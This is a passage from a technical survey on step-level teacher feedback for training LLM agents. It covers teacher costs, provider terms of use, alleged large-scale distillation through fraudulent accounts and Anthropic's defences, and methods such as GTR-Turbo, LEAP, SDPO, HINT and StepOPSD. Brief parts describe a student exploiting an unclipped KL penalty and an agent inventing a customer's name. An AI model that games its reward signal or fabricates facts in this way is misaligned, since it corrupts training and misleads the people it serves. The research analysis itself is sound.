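During training, κ falls steadily to a small positive value and ρ rises. Early on, all of a weak student's attempts in a group often fail, which leaves GRPO with nothing to compare, so the teacher provides most of the signal. Once the student succeeds 70% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, and the reward can take over. The reward can also strengthen good actions that the teacher wouldn't have chosen. On ALFWorld and WebShop, all three students that Tan and colleagues trained ended up with higher success rates than their teachers, by 3.1 to 7.0 percentage points. The reported percentages are consistent with 128 tasks per test.

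Keeping κ and ρ constant lowered the average success rate from 83.9% to 74.1%. Nearly two-thirds of that drop came from the smallest student on WebShop, whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 49.2%. On ALFWorld, switching abruptly from OPD to GRPO after 80 steps also worked less well than the gradual change.

Nobody has compared the three kinds of fading on the same task. GTR's corrections might be safe to withdraw if another source of feedback on the agent's reasoning replaced them.

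## What an external teacher costs and who may use one

Many of the methods described so far query the teacher at every turn, and SAGE-OPD requires a verdict in addition to the usual grading. A developer who rents the teacher from a company pays for each query, and the company's terms may forbid training a model on the answers.

### Paying for the same text repeatedly

Providers usually charge one price for each token a model reads and a higher price for each token it writes. The bill for a teacher is then

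cost = attempts × turns × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)

with both token counts averaged over the turns.

The number of tokens read can grow surprisingly fast. Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens to an attempt, and the developer sends the teacher the whole history every time. The teacher reads 500 tokens at turn 1, 1,000 at turn 2 and 25,000 at turn 50, which makes

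500 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 637,500 tokens

The attempt contains only 25,000 tokens, so the developer pays for each token about 25 times on average. The total cost grows with the square of the number of turns, so reading an attempt of 100 turns would cost about four times as much.

*Caching* makes this much cheaper. The provider stores its computations on one query and charges less if the next query begins with exactly the same text. In the example, only 25,000 of the tokens are new. If the other 612,500 cost a tenth of the normal price, the reading bill falls by 86%. But if the program replaces a turn with a corrected version, or deletes old reasoning as some chat formats do, everything after the change counts as new text.

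Prices change often, and OpenAI's agreement with its business customers lets new prices take effect 14 days after the company posts them. The table below therefore uses illustrative round prices of $2 per million tokens read ($0.20 if cached) and $10 per million tokens written. In the table, the teacher writes 300 tokens per turn, and the software attempt has the average length given in Zhang's survey.

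| | 50-turn example | Software attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 50 | 64 |
| Tokens in the full history | 25,000 | 131,000 |
| Tokens the teacher reads | 637,500 | 4.26 million |
| Cost per attempt without caching | $1.43 | $8.71 |
| Cost per attempt with caching | $0.32 | $1.28 |
| Cost of 25,600 attempts without caching | $36,500 | $223,000 |
| Cost of 25,600 attempts with caching | $8,300 | $33,000 |

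Human labels for 25,600 attempts of 33 steps each would cost about $264,000 by the earlier estimate, so a model with caching is far cheaper. But the table may underestimate the cost of the teacher's writing, because many current models reason at length before they answer and providers generally charge for the reasoning too. If the teacher wrote 3,000 tokens per turn instead of 300, the cached cost of the 50-turn attempt would rise from $0.32 to $1.67, nearly all of it for writing.

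A developer can avoid most of the rereading by sending the teacher the finished attempt once and asking for comments on every turn. But a teacher that is shown how the attempt ended may criticize a sensible step that happened to fail, such as opening a cupboard that turned out to be empty. The comments also arrive too late to help the agent during that attempt.

### The bill for GTR

GTR, in which GPT-4o corrected a card-playing agent's thoughts, is one of the few methods with a published cost. Wei and colleagues trained the original LLaVA student for 15,000 steps on Points24 with three different correctors.

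| Corrector | Games the student won | Tokens | Cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 33.5 million | $147 | 86 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.5% | 33.8 million | $19 | 110 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 31.2 million | $4 | 56 hours |

GPT-4o cost about one cent per step. Each step used roughly 2,200 tokens however long the game had lasted, because the corrector received the current cards, formula and thought rather than the whole history. The later experiment with a Qwen student ran for 30,000 steps and cost $308. On ALFWorld, 20,000 steps cost $146.

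These costs are estimates from token counts. Both GPT-4o costs for Points24 work out to $4.375 per million tokens, which suggests that the researchers applied one average price to input and output tokens.

The student won 3% of its games before reinforcement learning, so each percentage point of improvement cost about $10 with GPT-4o and $5 with the 72-billion-parameter model. Although the 72-billion-parameter model cost less per point, it left the student winning far fewer games after the same number of steps. The smallest corrector was the worst value because the developer spent $4 on it and much more on 56 hours of training that produced no improvement.

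### Waiting for the teacher

For the Qwen student, training on Points24 took 86 hours with plain PPO and 191 with GTR. On ALFWorld, it took 70 hours with PPO and 164 with GTR. GTR added about 13 seconds per step on Points24 and 17 on ALFWorld. Training on the corrected thoughts took some of the extra time, but Wei and colleagues attribute most of it to calls to the external model.

The student's own hardware also costs money during the delay. Estimates elsewhere in the paper imply that one graphics processor costs about $1.29 per hour. At that rate, the additional hours cost $135 on Points24 and $121 on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld delay therefore cost nearly as much as the corrector. Wei and colleagues later avoided much of both costs by making a teacher from the student's earlier versions.

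Long software tasks would make the delay much worse if attempts ran one at a time. At 13 seconds per turn, the teacher would add 14 minutes to a 64-turn attempt and about eight months to 25,600 of them. Running 256 attempts in parallel would reduce this to less than a day. But the provider would then have to handle about 20 queries per second, averaging 66,500 tokens each, and providers limit how much a customer can send. A teacher probably also takes longer to review a long software history than a few playing cards.

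How much of the delay a developer can avoid depends on what the teacher does. In GTR, the environment carries out the student's own action regardless of the correction, so the next turn can start before the correction arrives. The correction is needed only by the next update. The student has to wait when the teacher takes some of the turns, as in DAgger and Guided-OPD, or gives advice, as in COPD. COPD reduces the number of queries by letting the student choose when to query the teacher.

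### What the terms of use allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models to train competing ones. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing AI models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers to use the service to develop competing models, or to extract or replicate the models behind it.

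None of these clauses defines competition. An agent that only plays Points24 hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a general software agent could well do so, even if a university trained it and released it for free. The clauses contain no exception for academic research, although Anthropic's allows uses that the company expressly approves.

OpenAI's wording applies equally to a teacher's score for a step and its rewrite of that step, because both are output. The agreement makes two exceptions, which also appear in an older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services, and they may train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. A private process reward model that sorts steps into good and bad ones seems to fit the second exception. It's less clear whether the developer could use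 that model to train a competing agent, since the agent would still learn indirectly from OpenAI's output.

A developer who relies on this exception should check that it still applies. The current version of the contract is dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks it. The page showed no later change as of 21 October.

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic own the output they receive, but the same contract restricts how they may use it. Anthropic transfers its rights in the output only to customers who comply with its terms. It also forbids customers to help anyone else do what the terms prohibit, which could matter to researchers who want to publish a dataset of Claude's corrections.

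### Does copyright protect a model's answers?

Contracts matter here because copyright may give providers little protection. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that copyright protects the work of human authors, and that courts and most copyright offices don't regard an AI system as an author. If nobody holds copyright in Claude's answers, training on them doesn't infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its text, and that copyright doesn't cover methods or functional processes.

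OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts allow for this doubt by giving the customer the provider's rights in the output "if any". But Karim's argument concerns copyright and doesn't make a breach of contract lawful. A developer who signed up for Claude and trained a competing agent on its answers could lose access whatever a court decides about copyright, because Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken its rule against doing so.

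### Accusations of large-scale distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
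|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method but objects when competitors use it without permission. It argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the practice undermines American export controls. Its accusation against DeepSeek is directly relevant to step-level feedback because, by Anthropic's account, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

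Some of the alleged numbers are small by the standards of agent training. If GTR sends one query per step, 150,000 exchanges would cover ten runs of 15,000 steps. A developer who consulted a teacher at every turn of 25,600 software attempts would send about 1.6 million queries. So volume alone can't show whether queries come from a company copying a rival or from a large research project. Anthropic says it looks for high volume together with repetitive queries aimed at a narrow set of abilities. An honest project with a corrector would also produce this pattern, because the corrector gets the same instructions thousands of times, but the project wouldn't use fraudulent accounts.

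In September 2026, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already accused. The advisory alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

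The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, but the advisory's dates contain a mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 for R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but it couldn't have used them for the original R1, which came out well before either.

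The Chinese government threatened "countermeasures" in response to possible American restrictions, Martindale (2026) reported on 18 September in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The threat doesn't settle whether the companies did what the agencies allege. The day after Anthropic's original accusations, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three companies. The article quotes no response from them.

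Lichtenberg found little sympathy for Anthropic among commentators. They pointed out that it had itself faced lawsuits over its training data, including one from authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. It settled that suit for $1.5 billion in September 2025. This is a fair challenge to a company that objects to others' use of its output, but it doesn't make the alleged use of fraudulent accounts any more acceptable.

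### Anthropic's defences

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Only Anthropic can see the traffic behind this estimate. The figure also seems to cover only reasoning tokens, the text Claude writes before its answer. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens.

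This reasoning is valuable for training. Xu (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the defences, describes a test in which Anthropic trained students on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning thus lowered the student's score by 8.6 points. The score was still high, but Xu doesn't give the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much the summaries helped.

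A developer can use a judge or corrector without seeing its private reasoning, because its answer is the score or corrected thought. Restricting access to reasoning therefore hinders step-level teaching less than it hinders copying complete demonstrations. The contract is probably a bigger barrier than this restriction for a developer who wants such a teacher.

The defences affect honest customers too. Xu reports that Anthropic's filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and that since 24 September the company has charged for requests that such a filter blocks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that a legitimate customer can therefore pay for a request and get no response. At an error rate of 0.1%, a project with 1.6 million queries would lose about 1,600 of them. A research project could lose many more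 if its queries resemble those the filter is meant to catch. By Xu's account, Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise American companies that suspect large-scale distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that they are less useful for training. If a company did this to a researcher by mistake, the researcher might never find out, whereas a blocked request is visible. The damage could be serious if the teacher is a corrector, because the student learns to copy the corrector's text.

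### Research with a rented teacher

A study that depends on a closed model may become impossible to repeat. Anthropic can end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and OpenAI reserves the right to update its services periodically. If OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that GTR used, other researchers could no longer run the method as published.

Saving the teacher's answers solves only part of this problem. Anyone can download a fixed set of demonstrations and repeat the training, but in an on-policy method the student writes new attempts in every run and reaches situations that the saved answers don't cover. A second GTR student, for example, might misread different cards and need new corrections. Other researchers could still use the saved corrections to check the teacher's accuracy and to fine-tune a student on the same text, though this fine-tuning would be a weaker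 test of the method.

Private data is another obstacle. An agent's history contains everything the agent has seen, which in a hospital or bank may include patients' records or customers' accounts. Sending each turn to an external teacher means sending those records too. OpenAI's *Business Terms* prohibit customers from processing health information protected by American law unless they have signed a separate agreement. OpenAI's newer contract also states that some services aren't designed for such information.

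The contracts limit what providers may do with the data. Anthropic may not train models on what its commercial customers send, and OpenAI may do so only if the customer explicitly agrees. Google treats paying and non-paying users differently. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, Google may use content from its unpaid services to improve its products. These limits don't help an organisation whose own rules forbid sending the data out.

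### Open-weight teachers

A developer can avoid most of these problems with an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download. The data can stay on the developer's computers, and nobody can withdraw or change the downloaded copy. The developer can also see the probability the model assigns to every token, which ordinary on-policy distillation needs. The developer still has to follow the model's licence.

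Running a large model privately can cost more than renting it, however. A 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 144 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so it needs at least four 40-gigabyte processors. At $1.29 per processor-hour, running four for 110 hours would cost about $570. Wei and colleagues estimate that using the same model through a provider would cost $19, a price that is possible because providers share hardware among many customers. To match it, the four processors would have to handle about 2,600 tokens per second, but the GTR run used fewer than 100. A private teacher makes more financial sense if it serves many attempts at once, or if it grades existing text in parallel instead of writing its own. Renting an open model is cheap, but it sends the data outside the organization again, and the provider may not return probabilities for text that the student wrote.

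The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months. Whether this matters depends on the task and the student. With the open 72-billion-parameter corrector, the Points24 student won just over a third as many games as with GPT-4o. Yet when the open model and GPT-4o played the game without tools, the open model won 5.6% of games, about twice as many as GPT-4o. As a corrector, GPT-4o may have benefited more from the program that lists solutions. This suggests that developers should choose a teacher by testing its corrections rather than by how well it plays.

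A small student may not need the strongest available teacher. In the ActionOPD experiments, both students finished more than 30 points below their open DeepSeek teacher. They still had plenty to learn from it, so a closed teacher a few points better would probably have made little difference. A gap of some months between open and closed models is more serious for a developer whose own model is already close to the best open ones, because on-policy distillation can't take a student beyond its teacher.

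Some of what a student model learns from an open teacher may have come originally from closed models. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Alibaba improved its Qwen models by distilling Claude and GPT, and many experiments on step-level feedback use Qwen models as students, teachers or both.

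## Replacing the stronger teacher

A developer who can't afford a stronger model, or isn't allowed to train on its answers, can still give an agent step-level feedback. But the teacher has to differ from the student in some useful way. If it were an exact copy reading the same text, both would assign the same probability to every token, and on-policy distillation would provide no signal. Some researchers therefore build a teacher that is more stable than the student by combining the student's earlier versions. Others give the teacher information the student lacks, such as where a needed object is or how the attempt ended.

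### A teacher made from earlier checkpoints

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's parameters after every batch of attempts, and some of the changes are mistakes caused by lucky or unlucky results. Averaging many saved copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, keeps the changes they share and partly cancels the others. GTR-Turbo (Wei and colleagues, December 2025), the successor to GTR, uses such an average, called a merged model, as the teacher in place of GPT-4o.

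They first tested the idea on checkpoints from a GTR run on Points24. At each update, they compared the current checkpoint with a model merged from all the earlier ones, and the merged model played better and more consistently. But GPT-4o had guided that run, so this test alone doesn't show that a merged teacher works without outside help.

A simple average has a weakness, because opposite changes to the same parameter cancel each other even when one of them matters. GTR-Turbo uses TIES merging (for "trim, elect sign and merge"), which has three steps:

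1. **Trim.** For each checkpoint, the program keeps the largest changes from the starting model and resets the rest to zero. GTR-Turbo keeps 80% of them.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each parameter, the program adds up the positive changes across all checkpoints and, separately, the negative ones. The larger total decides the sign.
3. **Merge.** The program averages only the changes that have this sign.

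Suppose one parameter has changed by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.2 in three checkpoints, and all three changes remain after trimming. The positive total is larger than the negative one, so TIES averages only +0.6 and +0.4, giving a merged change of +0.5. A simple average of all three would be about +0.27. On Points24, TIES gave better results than simple averaging, which also worked reasonably well.

The developer must also decide how much each checkpoint counts. A *simple moving average* weights them all equally:

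teacherₖ = (checkpoint₁ + … + checkpointₖ₋₁) / (k − 1)

An *exponential moving average* favours recent ones:

teacherₖ = α · checkpointₖ₋₁ + (1 − α) · teacherₖ₋₁

With α = 0.5, the latest checkpoint makes up half of the teacher, the one before it a quarter, and so on. This setting worked about as well as the simple average, which Wei and colleagues used in their main experiments. A much higher α makes the teacher nearly identical to the student, while a very low one keeps it close to the starting model for too long. With α = 0.1, for example, the starting model would still make up 59% of the teacher after five updates.

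### Imitation or a penalty

GTR-Turbo trains the agent's actions with PPO, as GTR does, and uses the merged teacher to guide the agent's thoughts. In the imitation version, the teacher receives the same cards as the student and writes its own thought, which the student trains to reproduce. Unlike GPT-4o in GTR, the merged teacher doesn't check or rewrite the student's thought.

In the other version, the teacher only grades the student's thought. The program subtracts a penalty from the reward for that turn:

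new reward = game reward − max(0, average of [log π_student − log π_teacher])

The average over the thought's tokens estimates the reverse KL divergence. The true divergence is never negative, but an estimate from a single thought can be. If the student gave each token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.8, the average would be ln(0.5/0.8), or about −0.47. Without the max, the student would receive a bonus of 0.47.

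When Wei and colleagues left out this limit, the estimate became more and more negative and the student moved away from its teacher. This result suggests that whether the student can exploit the KL penalty depends on how one estimates the divergence, although they describe the penalty as almost impossible to exploit. Three other estimates that can't go negative worked slightly less well than the clipped one.

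The penalty takes much less time than imitation, because the teacher doesn't have to write anything. It also leaves the student freer to explore. Extending the guidance from thoughts to actions made the agent perform worse, as it had in GTR.

### What GTR-Turbo achieved

The student in the main experiments was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Points24 games won | ALFWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
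| before reinforcement learning | 22.0% | 8% |
| PPO alone | 3.5% | 8% |
| GTR, with GPT-4o | 44.5% | 16% |
| GTR-Turbo, imitation | 48.0% | 12% |
| GTR-Turbo, KL penalty | 53.5% | 15% |

On Points24, the merged teacher clearly prevented the collapse seen with PPO alone. Its advantage over GPT-4o is less certain. If the test had 200 games, which would fit the reported percentages, the difference between 53.5% and 44.5% is 18 games, or a little under two standard errors. The paper also lists GTR at 41% in its cost comparison. Still, a merged model that needed no training of its own was at least as good a teacher as GPT-4o with a program that lists solutions.

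GPT-4o helped more at the start of training, when the student had little experience, but only the merged teacher improved along with the student.

The ALFWorld figures are again the highest points on the training curves. PPO alone solved 40% of the simplest tasks, which only require moving one object, and none of the tasks in the other five types. GTR-Turbo with the KL penalty also solved 40% of the simplest tasks, plus 7% to 14% of the tasks in each of four other types. GPT-4o solved 42% of all tasks, so it had much more household knowledge than the student could gain through 20,000 steps of training.

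A merged teacher might help only by limiting how much the student changes, since any penalty for moving away from a fixed model slows harmful changes. Wei and colleagues tested this by using the starting model as the teacher. The student didn't improve steadily, and GPT-5.2's ratings of its reasoning showed signs of collapse, so the teacher has to incorporate what the student has learned. Fine-tuning the student on the games it won also failed, because there were too few of them.

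The trained agent also won a larger share of games with one attempt at each than the starting model did with 32, even though a single success in those 32 counted as a win. This suggests training taught it something new instead of just making its occasional successes more frequent. However, the starting model did no better with 32 attempts than with 16. If it used the low-randomness setting from training, its attempts may have been too similar to show everything it could do.

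GTR-Turbo still relied on a larger model for some of its training data. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on example responses, and those for ALFWorld came from GPT-4V. A newer student, Qwen3-VL-8B, could skip this stage on ALFWorld. It also learned to operate Android phones, succeeding 80.2% of the time with GTR-Turbo and 75.0% with PPO alone.

Wei and colleagues warn that the method can fail when the student's initial success rate is below about 5%. A student whose checkpoints almost never win can learn little from their average, so it needs an external teacher. The LLaVA model in the original GTR experiments would fall below this threshold, since it initially won 3% of its games.

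### Checking the savings

The paper states that GTR-Turbo cuts training time by 50% and computing cost by 60% compared with GTR. The paper's figures support the time claim in both environments, but they support the cost claim only on Points24.

| Method | Points24: extra cost | Points24: time | ALFWorld: extra cost | ALFWorld: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | $0 | 86 hours | $0 | 70 hours |
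| GTR | $308 | 191 hours | $146 | 164 hours |
| GTR-Turbo, imitation | $217 | 168 hours | $152 | 118 hours |
| GTR-Turbo, KL penalty | $115 | 89 hours | $101 | 78 hours |

With the KL penalty, the extra cost fell by 63% on Points24 but by only 31% on ALFWorld. The imitation version cost slightly more than GTR on ALFWorld, and its student solved fewer tasks.

In these figures, GTR's extra cost is what OpenAI would charge for GPT-4o's tokens, while GTR-Turbo's is the rent for a second graphics processor, at about $1.29 an hour, to run the merged teacher. A change in either price would change the result. If GPT-4o's price fell by 63%, for example, the two methods would have the same extra cost on Points24.

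The figures also leave out the processor that trains the student, which GTR occupies for twice as long. Adding it at the same hourly rate brings the Points24 totals to $554 for GTR and $230 for GTR-Turbo with the KL penalty, a saving of 59%. On ALFWorld, the totals are $357 and $201, a saving of 44%, and the imitation version becomes cheaper than GTR, at $304.

### A teacher that knows where the mug is

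A teacher can also be useful because it has *privileged information*, facts that the student won't have once deployed. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) introduced LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), which relies on such information. In ALFWorld, the teacher gets the location of every important object from the simulator. In WebShop, it gets the attributes, options and price of a suitable product. In InterCode Bash, a set of command-line tasks, it gets a correct command.

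LEAP first fine-tunes the student on demonstrations and then works like DAgger with a better-informed teacher. The student attempts the training tasks without the hidden facts. The teacher reads each failed attempt together with these facts and rewrites the reasoning and action in the turns that need correction. Because the teacher has the hidden facts, it doesn't have to search for the object and can concentrate on how the student should have searched.

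In one case, the student had to find two cellphones and was opening drawers one after another. The teacher had information that a phone was on the desk. It didn't reveal this in its correction, but advised the student to look in places where phones are common, such as desks. The trained student later used the same approach to find a watch, checking a side table and a dresser instead of going through a row of shelves.

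The student was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, except on the command-line tasks, where the best results came from a 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o was the teacher.

| Environment | Student after demonstrations | Student after LEAP | GPT-4o without hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms (success) | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop (score out of 100) | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
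| InterCode Bash (success) | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The student beat GPT-4o easily on ALFWorld, narrowly on WebShop and hardly at all on the command-line tasks. However, GPT-4o was tested without the hidden facts it had when teaching, so the result is less surprising than if the student had beaten GPT-4o with those facts. Progress was also uneven. On ALFWorld, the success rate rose to 91.0% in the first round, fell to 83.6% in the second and recovered to 91.8% in the third.

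### How much a teacher should reveal

A teacher that uses its hidden facts too freely gives advice the student can't follow. Choudhury and Sodhi express this in a bound on the student's average reward per turn:

student's reward ≥ teacher's reward − H · (ε + γ)

Here H measures how much deviating from the teacher reduces reward, and γ is a training error that should shrink over the rounds. The *realizability gap*, ε, is the average distance between the teacher's choices and those of the best policy that uses only the history. Giving the teacher hidden facts raises its reward but can widen this gap.

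In the earlier example, a mug is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards. A teacher that can see the mug always opens the right cupboard first. A student that can't see it can only choose each cupboard with probability 0.25. The distance between their choice probabilities is 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. If the teacher only recommends trying cupboards before open shelves, the student can follow the advice exactly and the distance is zero.

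Choudhury and Sodhi tested this trade-off by giving GPT-4o five different instructions, from ignoring the hidden facts to using them without restraint. After one round of LEAP on ALFWorld, the students succeeded 73.1% of the time with the most restrained teacher, 91.0% with the middle one and 5.2% with the least restrained. The last group did far worse than before that round. In one correction, their teacher sent the student straight to a stove burner on the grounds that the kettle was there, which the student had no way of knowing. Training on such text probably teaches a student to assert where things are without looking.

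The size of the teacher may not matter if it has the right amount of information. In another experiment, a copy of the 8-billion-parameter student with access to the hidden facts replaced GPT-4o as the teacher. Success on ALFWorld rose from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, the same final result as with GPT-4o. On WebShop, the student improved under its own guidance but didn't reach GPT-4o's score. ALFWorld's list of object locations is easy to turn into advice, but a teacher that knows the right product's attributes on WebShop must still work out how to search for it. A more capable teacher can probably make better use of the same facts there.

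### Grading an attempt in hindsight

LEAP's teacher has to write corrections, whereas in *self-distillation* the model grades the tokens of its own attempt after reading how the attempt turned out. COPD, in which a student can ask for advice, uses this technique with advised attempts, but the technique also works without an adviser. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). As in COPD, the signal for each token is the change in its log-probability once the model has read the extra information, which here is the feedback on its attempt. In one example, the model was asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote a correct one, and the feedback was not to include n. After reading this, the model gave a much lower probability to the part of its code that extended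 the range to n, and nearly the same probabilities as before to the rest.

Bayes' rule helps to explain why a model can teach itself in this way. If the feedback is simply that the attempt succeeded, and the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, then for any action

log π(action | history, success) − log π(action | history) = log (Q / V)

where Q is the chance of success after the action and V the chance before it. The signal is positive if the action raises the chance of success and negative if it lowers it, so it measures progress.

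Suppose the household agent would take the cup with probability 0.7, go to the other countertop with probability 0.2 and open the microwave with probability 0.1. Its chances of success after these actions are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, so V is 0.26. Given that the attempt succeeded, a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would lower the probability of taking the cup to 0.27 and raise that of going to the countertop to 0.62. This requires no larger model, but real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly, and a model with poor estimates of which actions lead to success will also grade them poorly in hindsight.

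Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on programming problems, where a failed program returns an error message or a failed test. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 27.9% of 131 recent problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

On science questions and single tool calls, the environment returned only a score, so SDPO used a successful attempt from the same group as feedback on the failed ones. Averaged over two models, SDPO scored 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Both methods had the same results to learn from, so SDPO's lead must come from using them better.

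Self-grading also needs a stable grader. When the grader changed with every update, the student peaked at 36.1% on the programming problems and training eventually broke down. The student reached 48.8% when the grader kept its initial parameters, and 49.3% when the grader was an exponential moving average of the student. GTR-Turbo uses the same kind of average, but this one changes much more slowly (α = 0.01). The student did best, at 50.6%, with a grader held close to the starting model.

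### When a full solution misleads

Each problem in these experiments takes a single response. The obvious way to extend the method to agents is to give the grading model a complete successful attempt at the same task, written in advance by another model, and have it grade every turn of the student's attempt. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on tasks from WebShop and from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and found that it does harm.

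| 4-billion-parameter student | τ-bench, shop | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| grader reads a full successful attempt | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| grader reads the environment's reply to that turn | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 65.0% |
| grader reads a short diagnosis of that turn (HINT) | 34.9% | 68.8% |

The full solution also made a 30-billion-parameter student worse than before training. The researchers trained each of these students only once, but the same harm appeared in all six combinations of student and test.

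Bayes' rule suggests the reason. A grader that has read one solution assigns higher probability to actions that fit it, which may not help the student. If the solution opens the microwave at turn 4, the grader favors opening it even when the student hasn't found the mug yet. The least restrained teacher in LEAP caused similar damage by assuming facts the student didn't have.

In HINT, Liu and colleagues' remedy, the model reads the whole record after each attempt and writes a short diagnosis of every turn. The grader then sees only the diagnosis, the environment's immediate reply and the final result. In one attempt, the agent made up a customer's name and searched for it, and the environment replied that there was no such user. A grader that saw only this reply penalized the name. With the diagnosis, the grader penalized the choice of search tool, since the agent should have asked the customer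 for a name first. Across all turns with a wrong tool, the share of the signal that fell on the tool's name rose from 2.2% to 37.6% with the diagnosis.

HINT made one attempt per task where GRPO made eight, and used about half the computing time. Its lead over GRPO in the shop tasks is small, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. One of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses and judged 32% to be wrong or useless. The student never copies a diagnosis, so a bad one distorts the grades for only one turn. A student trained directly on the corrected actions that came with the diagnoses had a success rate 5.8 points lower in the shop tasks.

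*HINT-SD* (2026) uses hindsight to find the turns that caused a failure and grades only those. On software-function calls and everyday app tasks, it reports better results than grading every turn.

### Letting the reward set the direction

A developer can also limit the damage from a bad grader by using it only to set how strongly the student learns from each token. The final reward determines whether the token becomes more or less likely. *What and When to Distill* (2026), StepOPSD and TurnSight all use this approach.

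Zhang, Lin and Wu (2026), in *StepOPSD*, start from the GRPO advantage A of an attempt. The program cuts the attempt into steps and removes the environment's observations. A recent copy of the student, refreshed every ten updates, then grades each step of a failed attempt after reading the first successful attempt in the same group. If Δ is the change in a token's log-probability caused by this extra information, the token's weight is

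w = 2σ(sign(A) · Δ), limited to the range from 1 − α to 1 + α

and its new advantage is

A_new = (1 − λ) · A + λ · w · A

Since σ(0) = 1/2, w is 1 when the extra information makes no difference. Suppose a failed attempt has A = −1, and the grader lowers the log-probability of taking the cup by 0.96. Then 2σ(0.96) is about 1.45, which the default limit of α = 0.2 caps at 1.2. With λ = 0.2, the advantage becomes −1.04. If the grader raises the log-probability of the later use of the microwave, the penalty there shrinks, but no further than −0.96. A final adjustment gives every step the same average change, so that long steps don't dominate.

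The weight is always positive, so it can't reverse the direction of an update. It also can't create a signal, so groups in which every attempt failed remain as uninformative as under GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues compared StepOPSD with GRPO, self-distillation alone, a simple sum of the two, and SDAR, an earlier method that sets the amount of self-distillation for each token. The table gives StepOPSD's best setting for each student and task.

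| Training | ALFWorld, 1.7 billion | ALFWorld, 3 billion | Search, 1.7 billion | Search, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% | 21.9% | 24.8% | 31.7% |
| self-distillation alone | 14.1% | 23.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 42.1% | 70.0% | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| GRPO plus self-distillation | 32.0% | 81.2% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| SDAR | 53.9% | 84.4% | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| StepOPSD | 56.3% | 83.6% | 42.0% | 44.5% |

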